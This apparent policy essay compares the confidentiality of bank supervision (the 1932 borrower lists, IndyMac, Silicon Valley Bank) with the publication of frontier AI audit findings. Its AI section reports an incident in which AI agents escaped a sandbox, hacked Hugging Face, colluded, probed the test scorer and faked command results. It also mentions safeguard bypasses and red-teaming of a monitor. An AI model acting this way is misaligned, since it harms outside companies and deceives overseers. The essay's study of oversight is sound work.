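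The agencies have become more open about their procedures. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports that the OCC substantially revised its enforcement manual and, for the first time, published its manual on MRAs. Outsiders can now read the instructions OCC examiners follow when writing a confidential finding, which makes it easier to question the policy, but outsiders still cannot check how examiners applied it to a particular bank.

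## Cases in which supervisory secrets became public

Outsiders can rarely check how supervisors treated a particular bank unless someone leaks confidential information, or the bank fails and the government publishes a review of its supervision.

### The 1932 lists of borrowers

The best evidence that naming weak banks can hurt them comes from the Great Depression. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal agency, began lending to struggling banks in February 1932 and kept their names secret. In July, Congress required monthly reports on new borrowers, which congressional clerks were supposed to keep confidential. But South Trimble, the clerk of the House of Representatives, released the first report, and newspapers began printing the names on August 22.

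That first list covered only loans authorized from July 21 to July 31 (Anbil and Vossmeyer 2017, *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities*). It left off a bank whose loan was authorized on July 20, even if that bank was just as weak as one approved a day later. Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, used this cutoff to compare similar banks and found that depositors withdrew more from those on the lists. She concluded that an emergency lender should never reveal its borrowers.

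A 2015 draft of her study put the loss at 5 to 7 percent of the ratio of deposits to assets, according to *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior* (Vossmeyer 2016). Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $65 million in deposits, and its ratio falls by 5 percent, from 65 to 61.75. If the bank borrows to replace the lost deposits, its assets stay the same and it has lost $3.25 million in deposits. If it sells assets to pay depositors, deposits and assets both shrink, and it would have to lose $8.5 million in deposits to reach the same ratio. The loss of deposits could therefore have been well above 5 percent.

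The harm may not have lasted. In her 2017 working paper, also called *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis*, Anbil reported that the stigma on the first banks named faded once later lists named others. The abstract of the published article omits this result.

Publication also discouraged banks from asking for help. Vossmeyer counted applications from five states and found that new applicants fell from 3.45 a day before the first list to 0.60 a day afterward. Part of the decline was probably because some banks had already applied or had closed. But the RFC rejected applications at about the same rate as before, so fear of rejection does not explain the decline.

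Stronger banks could instead get emergency loans from the Federal Reserve's discount window, which kept its borrowers' names secret. *The Quality of Banks at Stigmatized Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2019) finds that after the leak only weaker banks used the RFC, while the discount window attracted stronger ones. A named borrower was then more likely to be a weak bank, so depositors had more reason to withdraw their money.

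Disclosure caused harm in this case. But the lists revealed that a bank had borrowed, not what an examiner thought of it, and depositors had no federal insurance until 1934. Researchers disagree about the overall effect. Vossmeyer notes that James Butkiewicz found that publication offset the RFC's early success, while Joseph Mason, using data on individual banks, found positive effects.

Banks still avoid emergency loans for fear of looking weak. Armantier, Cipriani and Sarkar found clear evidence of this at the discount window between 2014 and 2024, even though the Federal Reserve now waits about two years before it names borrowers. Even a long delay may therefore not remove this fear, perhaps because other lenders can guess who has borrowed.

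### Hiding and revealing information in 1933

New York did the opposite in 1933, when state regulators stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years. The national regulator continued to publish those of national banks. *Information Management in Times of Crisis* (Anderson and Copeland, 2019) found that state banks had significantly smaller deposit outflows than national banks that year. Their deposits were about 4 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. The advantage disappeared in 1934, after deposit insurance began.

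This fits the models in which withholding information prevents runs, though it concerns ordinary accounts rather than supervisors' opinions. It also suggests that secrecy matters less to insured depositors.

The national bank holiday of March 1933 revealed supervisors' opinions of individual banks. The government closed every bank and let the ones it judged sound reopen first, so customers could infer that supervisors had doubts about a bank that reopened late. Jaremski and Richardson found that banks that reopened quickly received more deposits than banks that reopened a few weeks later, and that the stigma lasted through the decade. Counties whose banks reopened late lost deposits to other counties, but this had no measurable effect on how fast their economies recovered. Disclosing supervisors' opinions can therefore do lasting harm to individual banks without much harm to the local economy.

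### The run on IndyMac

IndyMac was a California savings bank that made mortgages, often without checking borrowers' incomes, and sold them to investors. When investors stopped buying in late 2007, it was left with $10.7 billion of loans it could not sell. On June 26, 2008, Senator Charles Schumer wrote to its regulators, suggesting that it was close to failure, and the letter became public. Depositors withdrew $1.55 billion, about 8 percent of the bank's deposits. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which then supervised savings banks, closed IndyMac on July 11.

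The agency's director, John Reich, called Senator Schumer "the immediate cause" of the failure, HousingWire reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OTS officials also said the letter had scared off an investment firm that might have put in about $1 billion.

The Treasury inspector general's *Material Loss Review of IndyMac Bank, FSB* (2009) examined these claims using the agency's files and interviews. It concluded that the run affected when the bank failed, but that unsafe management was the underlying cause. In March 2008, three months before the letter, the FDIC had calculated that IndyMac needed $2 billion to $3.5 billion to survive. The head of the investment firm told investigators that the firm had never been seriously interested and that the letter had not influenced its decision.

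OTS examiners gave IndyMac an overall CAMELS rating of 2 in every full examination from 2002 to 2007. They lowered it to 3 in January 2008 and later to 5. OTS took no enforcement action until June 20, 2008, six days before Schumer's letter, when it signed a confidential memorandum of understanding with the bank. The inspector general thought OTS should have acted more than two years before the bank failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators ignored ills at IndyMac*.

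OTS also let IndyMac count $18 million it received from its parent company in May 2008 as capital for March. This made the bank's public accounts look better and kept it in the "well capitalized" category. Without that money, IndyMac would have needed the FDIC's permission to keep taking certain deposits, according to ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*. Depositors who relied on the March figures were therefore misled.

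Schumer's letter probably made IndyMac fail sooner, which hurt uninsured depositors who had not yet withdrawn their money. It did not create the losses, which the FDIC estimated would cost the insurance fund $10.7 billion. The case is a poor guide to the effects of publishing examination findings, because the letter was a politician's warning, not a leaked examination report. If OTS had published its ratings, IndyMac's rating would have reassured depositors until January 2008.

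### What the Silicon Valley Bank review revealed

On April 28, 2023, seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review of how it had supervised the bank, along with the bank's supervisory ratings and letters. Barr, who led the review, wrote in his cover letter that the bank's managers had failed to control basic risks and that supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action" (Federal Reserve, 2023).

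In testimony to the Senate that March, Barr had already described much of what supervisors did:

| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Issued six findings about how the bank would meet large withdrawals |
| May 2022 | Issued three findings about the board, risk management and internal audit |
| Summer 2022 | Lowered the management rating to "fair", or 3, which triggered limits on growth |
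| November 2022 | Issued a finding about how the bank managed interest rate risk |

Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding and had not issued it when Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023. They were also planning to lower the bank's rating for interest rate risk, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

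The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, compared with about 10 at similar banks. A depositor who saw only that total could not have told whether the bank was short of cash or had weak paperwork. The Federal Reserve's list includes findings about the bank's outside suppliers and its checks on customers from countries under sanctions, neither of which caused the run, and it leaves out four open findings on consumer protection.

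Depositors could have learned the most important facts from Silicon Valley Bank's public accounts. At the end of 2022, the bank held bonds that had cost $91 billion but would have sold for about $76 billion, because interest rates had risen. The loss of roughly $15 billion nearly equaled its $16 billion of shareholders' equity. The bank's capital ratio did not reflect the loss, because accounting rules let a bank ignore such losses on bonds it intends to hold until they mature. The accounts also showed that nearly nine tenths of the bank's deposits were uninsured. Byrne Hobart, who writes a financial newsletter, pointed out the danger in February 2023.

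Most depositors either did not read the accounts or did not act on them. The run began after the bank announced on March 8 that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day.

The confidential findings would have been most useful early on. When supervisors issued the six findings in late 2021, the unrealized loss on those bonds was only about $1 billion, so the bank could have sold them at a relatively small loss to raise cash. Mehran and Spatt argue on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that outsiders might have warned of the danger if they had known more about the bank's investments and uninsured deposits. But the bank had already published the main figures, so their argument better supports disclosing supervisors' criticisms of its managers, which outsiders could not see.

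The review could not have harmed Silicon Valley Bank, which had already failed, but it did expose failings of its supervisors.

### Signature and First Republic

The FDIC published a report on Signature Bank on the same day as the Federal Reserve's review, according to bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. Signature, a New York bank, had lost about a fifth of its deposits within hours on March 10, and state regulators closed it two days later. The FDIC blamed poor management but admitted that it had too few examiners to staff the bank's examination team properly, which delayed some of its work. Examiners had rated Signature a 2 overall until the run.

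First Republic, a California bank with many wealthy customers, failed on May 1, and the FDIC published its report that September. The FDIC attributed the failure mainly to panic after the other two banks closed. Customers had withdrawn about $100 billion in the first quarter. Examiners had thought well of the bank before the run, but the FDIC conceded that they could have looked harder at how rising interest rates would affect the bank's low-rate mortgages.

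These differences affect what the public would have learned from publication. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors had written down serious criticisms that might have warned depositors. At First Republic, publishing the ratings would have made a vulnerable bank look safe. The Signature report showed that the supervisor itself was short of staff, which an agency could keep secret even if it published every rating on time.

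### Reviews after a failure as accountability

The law requires an inspector general to investigate when a bank failure causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, and to report within six months. Because the bank has already failed, publishing the report cannot start a run on it. The report also lets people outside the agency compare officials' public statements with their records. Investigators published evidence against Reich's accusation more than seven months after he made it.

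An agency's review of itself deserves more caution. Barr had been the Federal Reserve's head of supervision since July 2022, so his review covered his own tenure. It attributed part of the failure to weaker rules and less assertive supervision after 2018, and it stopped at March 8, the day before the run (Federal Reserve (2023)). The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* praises the review's frankness about supervisors but objects that it plays down the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases.

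The Federal Reserve's inspector general published a separate investigation that September, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The inspector general found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's risks and recommended that the Federal Reserve reassess how it supervises regional banks. The two investigations' agreement on this point makes it more credible, though Barr and the inspector general's investigators all worked for the Federal Reserve.

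Reviews can lead to changes, but it is hard to show that publication caused them. After the IndyMac report, OTS promised to create a unit in Washington to review how its regional offices supervised large savings banks. Congress abolished the agency soon afterward in the Dodd-Frank Act. After the 2023 bank failures, the Federal Reserve described extra examinations of banks exposed to interest rate and liquidity risk. The failures would have given supervisors reason to do this even if the reviews had stayed secret.

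The Silicon Valley Bank records also support opposite lessons. Publishing them gave both sides better evidence but did not settle what examiners should do. Barr's review called for faster and more forceful supervision, but those who think examiners spend too much time on minor matters can point to the findings about suppliers and sanctions. The OCC and FDIC rule of 2026, which reserves matters requiring attention (MRAs) largely for material financial risks, is closer to the second view.

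### Why failed banks are a poor sample

Suppose examiners find serious weaknesses at 1,000 banks. Managers at 980 of the banks fix the problems, and the public never hears about them. The other 20 banks fail, and the government publishes reviews of all 20. Someone who reads only the reviews will conclude that banks ignore serious findings and that supervisors let them, although this happened at only 2 percent of the banks.

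The evidence on runs has the same selection problem. Schumer's letter reached depositors when IndyMac was already desperate for money, so they had good reason to withdraw theirs. A similar criticism of a bank with plenty of capital might have caused no withdrawals. The 2023 reviews can't show how depositors react to bad ratings either, because the banks had already failed when the ratings were published.

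Leaks about banks that survived are therefore useful but rare. In July 2014, newspapers reported criticism of Deutsche Bank that US regulators had made privately the previous December. Mehran and Spatt report that the bank's shares fell 3 percent. They cite this and other leaks, including a list of supervisory concerns at seven regional banks, as evidence that disclosure need not cause runs. But leakers choose which findings to leak, so these cases are a selected sample too.

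The 1932 and 1933 episodes have less of this problem, because a date or a state's policy determined which banks were exposed. But they happened during a banking panic, when depositors were unusually nervous. To learn about ordinary times, researchers would need old examination reports from both surviving and failed banks. The OCC's proposed release of records after 25 years could supply some, if people ask for the files of banks that received no news coverage.

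## What is published today about audits of frontier AI developers

No agency examines American frontier AI developers the way the OCC examines banks, with access to any record and rules that keep the findings secret. Most of what the public knows about outside assessments of these companies comes from documents that the developers wrote or could edit before publication.

The most familiar document is the system card, a report that a developer publishes when it releases a model. It describes what the model can do, which dangers the developer tested for and what safeguards it added. It often summarizes external evaluations, in which people outside the company test the model or its safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose of these evaluations as confirming or adding evidence to claims about critical capabilities and safeguards.

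Developers decide which outside findings go into their system cards. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Another company preferred not to name the organizations that had evaluated its model.

### The Hugging Face reports

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit known software flaws. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two accounts of the incident came out on August 26. One was OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The other was *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR,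 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

The outside investigators disclosed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked some of the recorded results of their own commands, though only in small experiments.

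OpenAI set or negotiated the limits of the investigation:

- It chose the dates, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. They did not examine how well its safeguards worked, whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern or how it arose in training.
- It let them publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Their private report to OpenAI had more than 100.
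- It could redact any nonpublic information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents.
- It had deactivated that model, so the investigators could not run their own experiments on it.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe the gap, the investigators could have changed that statement. Readers would then have known that something was missing, but not what.

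OpenAI's own report traces the behavior to May, more than two months before the break-in, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. Readers therefore have outside evidence about one week in July but must rely largely on OpenAI's account of the two months before it.

Commenters on the LessWrong forum's copy of the investigation objected to these limits. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse METR access the next time. That goes too far, since the report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI. But the investigators, who unlike bank examiners needed the company's goodwill to get access, admit to some of this pressure. They write that they knew such a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this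 affected how they drafted and redacted it, though they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI responded to criticism before publication. It had planned to give the investigators two days on its premises. When their drafts pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and eventually shared nearly 1,200 transcripts in addition to the roughly 285 they had started with. It may have supplied the data to keep the gaps from appearing in print, although Wijk and colleagues credit its willingness to share. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

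### A government evaluation and a system card

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models, mostly with the developers' voluntary cooperation. In November 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it and its American counterpart published an evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with results on biology, cyberattacks, software development and safeguards. In most cases, the testers got around the model's built-in safeguards using public methods. The institutes did not publish the questions in their private tests.

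The two governments published that evaluation themselves, so Anthropic had less control over it than a developer has over its own system card. But Anthropic had provided access voluntarily, and a company that disliked the result could have declined the next test. The British institute had said earlier that year that it would publish only a selection of its results and keep details of its methods confidential, to prevent developers from manipulating the tests. In May 2024 it published results for five unnamed models.

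OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 summarized an estimate by METR, an outside evaluator, that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours. METR disclosed in its own, longer report that it had relied on OpenAI's assurances about some aspects of training, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

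According to Stan Ventures' summary of OpenAI's November 2025 policy, OpenAI reviews assessors' drafts only for confidential or risky details, not to influence their conclusions. Even if OpenAI follows that policy, readers cannot tell which details it removed unless the assessor is allowed to discuss them.

Anthropic has let METR, an outside evaluator, read material that it redacts from its public risk reports. These reports are longer than the risk sections of a system card and argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) is based on the unredacted version of one report and assesses Anthropic's redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on five passages missing from the public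 version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Readers of these reviews still can't see the hidden passages, but they get an outsider's opinion on whether Anthropic had good reason to hide them.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how to comply. Companies that sign it must generally use independent outside evaluators, but the results go into a report for the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary only to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and the developer may remove sensitive details.

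Three American states have passed laws that DLA Piper (2026) describes as very similar apart from Illinois's audit provisions. The table shows the main disclosures under the European and state rules.

| Law | What the developer must publish | What goes only to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A summary of the training data; summaries of the safety framework and model report where necessary | The full framework and model report; serious incidents |
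| California SB 53 | Its safety framework; a report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | Its safety framework; a report on each new model | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same documents as in California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each annual audit | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours; summaries of risks from internal use |

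New York has put its AI oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither New York nor California required independent audits. California then passed laws on AI auditing in September.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the most detailed terms for audits. From January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's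 premises.

The auditor must report any material deviation from the law's requirements, with an explanation and any recommendations. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must also describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

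Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, and the auditor finds that the developer skipped the test for one model. The auditor would have to describe the lapse in its report if it was material, and the public would read about it within a month, whether or not the developer had since run the test, though the developer could black out the test questions. If the developer had never promised such a test in its framework, the auditor would have much less to report, because the auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether a model is safe.

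The state may see no more of the report than the public does. The law gives the Illinois emergency management agency and the attorney general access to the report on request, but with the same redactions permitted. It allows for the possibility that they obtain an unredacted report, since it exempts any they hold from public records requests, but it gives them no clear right to demand one. A bank cannot redact an examination report before its supervisor reads it.

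Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. Starting in 2029, the agency must publish combined information about incidents each year, without names. Leaving out names may do little to hide a company's identity, since few developers are large enough to have many incidents.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow, mostly requiring death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. If nobody was hurt, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if a model had used deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

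### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

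The outside auditor's findings go to the board committee. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) do not require anyone to publish these findings or send them to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also names no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire a strict auditor, keep every finding private and still honor the accord. Two companies could also announce clean audits that tested entirely different things.

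The accord itself is public. In August, the administration agreed with leading AI companies on a separate voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models, but did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Bank examination findings are secret too, but anyone can read the rules and manuals that examiners follow.

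### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. The negotiations that followed were largely about what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over this because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

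The terms they have announced differ considerably:

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Anthropic, second tier | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Similar to the second tier |
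| OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

Six METR employees have had laptops, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic since October. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic compared the arrangement to that of resident examiners at large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Unlike those examiners, METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without permission.

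On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI presents the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

He also quotes an unusual restriction on Apollo, which can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. If logs show this, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken claims by employees,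 but it also makes unrecorded failures hard to publish.

CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the episode could discourage other employees from volunteering problems.

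Business ties could also affect an evaluator's independence. Anthropic will pay Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to evaluate it. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators opposed significant commercial ties of this kind. A paid evaluator with other business to lose has less reason to write a harsh report, even though nothing in the announced terms would stop it from publishing one.

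Some critical findings have become public. METR's *Updates* (2026) announced in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Whether anyone has measured the reaction

No study appears to have measured how investors, customers or developers react to published AI audit findings. Event studies like those on bank stress tests would be difficult. Privately held developers have no daily share price, and at a company as large as Google, other news could easily obscure the effect of a finding about one model on the share price. The two Hugging Face reports also came out on the same day, so a reaction to them could not be attributed to the outside investigation alone.

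Researchers could use records of how much each business spends on each developer's models to check whether businesses move their work to a competitor after a critical report. They would have to separate the report's effect from the effects of changes in price and performance, which also lead customers to switch.

Researchers could study developers by following companies after they receive poor public grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, and its highest grade to Anthropic, partly for relatively strong transparency. Because disclosure counts toward the grades, a company could improve its grade by publishing more without making its models safer, so researchers would also need a measure of safety that does not depend on what the company publishes.

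## Which bank rules fit AI audit findings and which do not

Supervisors keep examination findings confidential because publication could start a run and because banks may be more candid in private. Confidentiality is workable because supervisors can demand records and order repairs themselves. They publish stress test results because comparable banks take the same test, investors can act on the results, and a bank that does badly has a way to recover. Only some of these conditions hold for AI developers.

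### Who has applied bank supervision to AI

Wills makes the best-known argument for bank-style supervision of AI companies in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He borrows two powers from bank supervisors, access to a company's private information and discretion to act on it. Under his proposal, the law would forbid companies to train the most powerful models unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin by collecting reports and spreading good practice, and could later delay a release or revoke a license. Wills admits that supervisors might defer to companies that pay much higher salaries, and that the supervisors' files would attract hackers. In the abstract of his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work, and claims that frontier AI is such a case.

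Wills's summary is more about what supervisors should learn than what they should publish. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong essay that builds on his work, adds that promising confidentiality is one of the main ways supervisors get cooperation. That secrecy also makes it easier for supervisors to be lenient without anyone noticing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) draws on financial auditing, aviation, product safety and penetration testing (hiring experts to attack a company's own computer systems), but does not use bank examination as a model. It proposes that private auditors do the audits and that a nonprofit inspect the auditors. The nonprofit's standards would need government approval. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed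 was fair.

Dario Amodei cited bank supervision when he proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, calls the comparison apt in *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى «رقابة لصيقة»*, a newspaper column in Arabic. He wants AI companies to prove that staff could shut a system down in scenarios they had not seen beforehand. He says the Federal Reserve also keeps its stress test scenarios secret, but banks had the proposed scenarios for the 2026 test by October 2025.

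Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law scholar, objects that the evaluators Amodei proposes could only investigate and report. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop an activity or replace its managers. In ifeng's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, she says evaluators whom the company chooses, restricts and may ignore would resemble an internal compliance department.

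Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue more broadly in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that governments keep stretching rules written for other industries instead of passing laws suited to new technology. They cite the proposal to copy FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, as an example. Their warning applies to bank rules too, which is a reason to test each assumption separately.

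### Whether the reasons for secrecy hold

The danger of a run mostly disappears for AI developers. If a tenth of a developer's customers switch to a competitor, the developer loses revenue, but the remaining customers can still use its model and, unlike depositors, have no reason to rush to leave. Lenders could become nervous about a developer that had borrowed heavily to build data centers, though few audit findings would bear directly on its ability to repay.

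Attackers create a different danger. If an auditor publishes a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, thousands of people could use it before the developer fixes the problem. This is, by inference, the closest AI equivalent of a bank run, because publication causes harm faster than anyone can respond. That is a reason to withhold the method, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that the safeguards failed.

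The argument about candor probably applies at least as strongly to AI. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access, and press criticism after an incident report could lead developers to obscure safety information. Employees may also hold back for reasons that have little to do with publication. Mikita Balesni, one of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October, said former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. If he is right, keeping audit reports secret would not reassure these employees, who would need protection from their employer.

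The comparison with banks is weakest on compulsory access. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, told CNBC that evaluators have no veto. Even a proposed federal framework with mandatory testing would not let the government's evaluator block a release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest a partial substitute from financial auditing, which is that the auditor should assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason.

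Bank examiners report to an agency that can act on a finding even if it is kept secret. If a private evaluator keeps an AI audit finding secret, the developer may be the only other party that knows, and it may have the most to lose by acting. The bank precedent therefore supports secrecy only for findings that also go to someone who can make the developer fix the problem. This is an inference from the way bank supervisors justify secrecy.

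Who pays for an audit matters less when the audited company cannot replace the auditor. Banks pay fees that fund their supervisors, but they cannot dismiss an examiner who writes a harsh report. An AI developer can often choose its auditor and decide whether to rehire it. Brundage and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it before Enron's accounting scandal. They want researchers to study alternatives, such as payment by insurers or from an industry levy.

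### Whether the reasons for publication hold

AI developers do not yet face a common test. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors use different scoring rules and assumptions about attackers, which can make comparisons meaningless. Suppose one model solves each hacking task in a set in 10 percent of attempts, and another does so in 35 percent. An auditor gives the first model ten independent attempts at each task and the second only one, and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The first model will then score about 65 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and look more dangerous than the second, which will score about 35 percent.

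AI audits also have no obvious equivalent to the single hypothetical recession used in bank stress tests. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that analysts generally cannot list the dangerous scenarios for AI agents in advance. It recommends reverse stress testing, which starts from a failure and works backward to what could cause it. This might find different scenarios at each company, making the results hard to compare. A successful search would also produce instructions for causing the failure, which nobody should publish while they still work.

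Audit results can go out of date faster than bank ratings because a developer may change a model within days. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each conclusion, such as the model version tested, and withdraw the conclusion when those conditions no longer hold.

A common test is practical because there are so few companies. The LessWrong essay counts three to six American companies at the frontier, far fewer than the 32 banks in the latest stress test. Brundage and colleagues guess that a basic audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, so the price need not rule out an audit.

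It is harder to find an equivalent for the audience that reads bank results. A depositor who reads a bad result can withdraw money, and a business can stop buying a model. But someone who has never used the model could still be a victim of an attack planned with its help, and has no money or business to withdraw. Publication would have to protect that person indirectly, through large customers, insurers, voters and legislators. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using securities law to make AI companies, including large private ones, report material impacts. Investors could act on those reports, but the reports could miss harm to outsiders that costs the company nothing.

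The United States has no settled remedy for an AI developer that does badly in an audit. In 2009 the Treasury offered capital to banks that fell short in the stress tests, but money would not make a dangerous model safe. Someone would have to delay, restrict or repair it. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The government can therefore intervene, but a developer cannot easily predict when. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* calls for published thresholds, fixed timelines and clear outcomes.

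Congress is considering a more regular process. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed organizations to judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* by amuse on X. The act would also allow emergency restrictions when catastrophe is imminent. Representative Josh Gottheimer wants the government to review the most advanced models itself.

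### Tests that stop working

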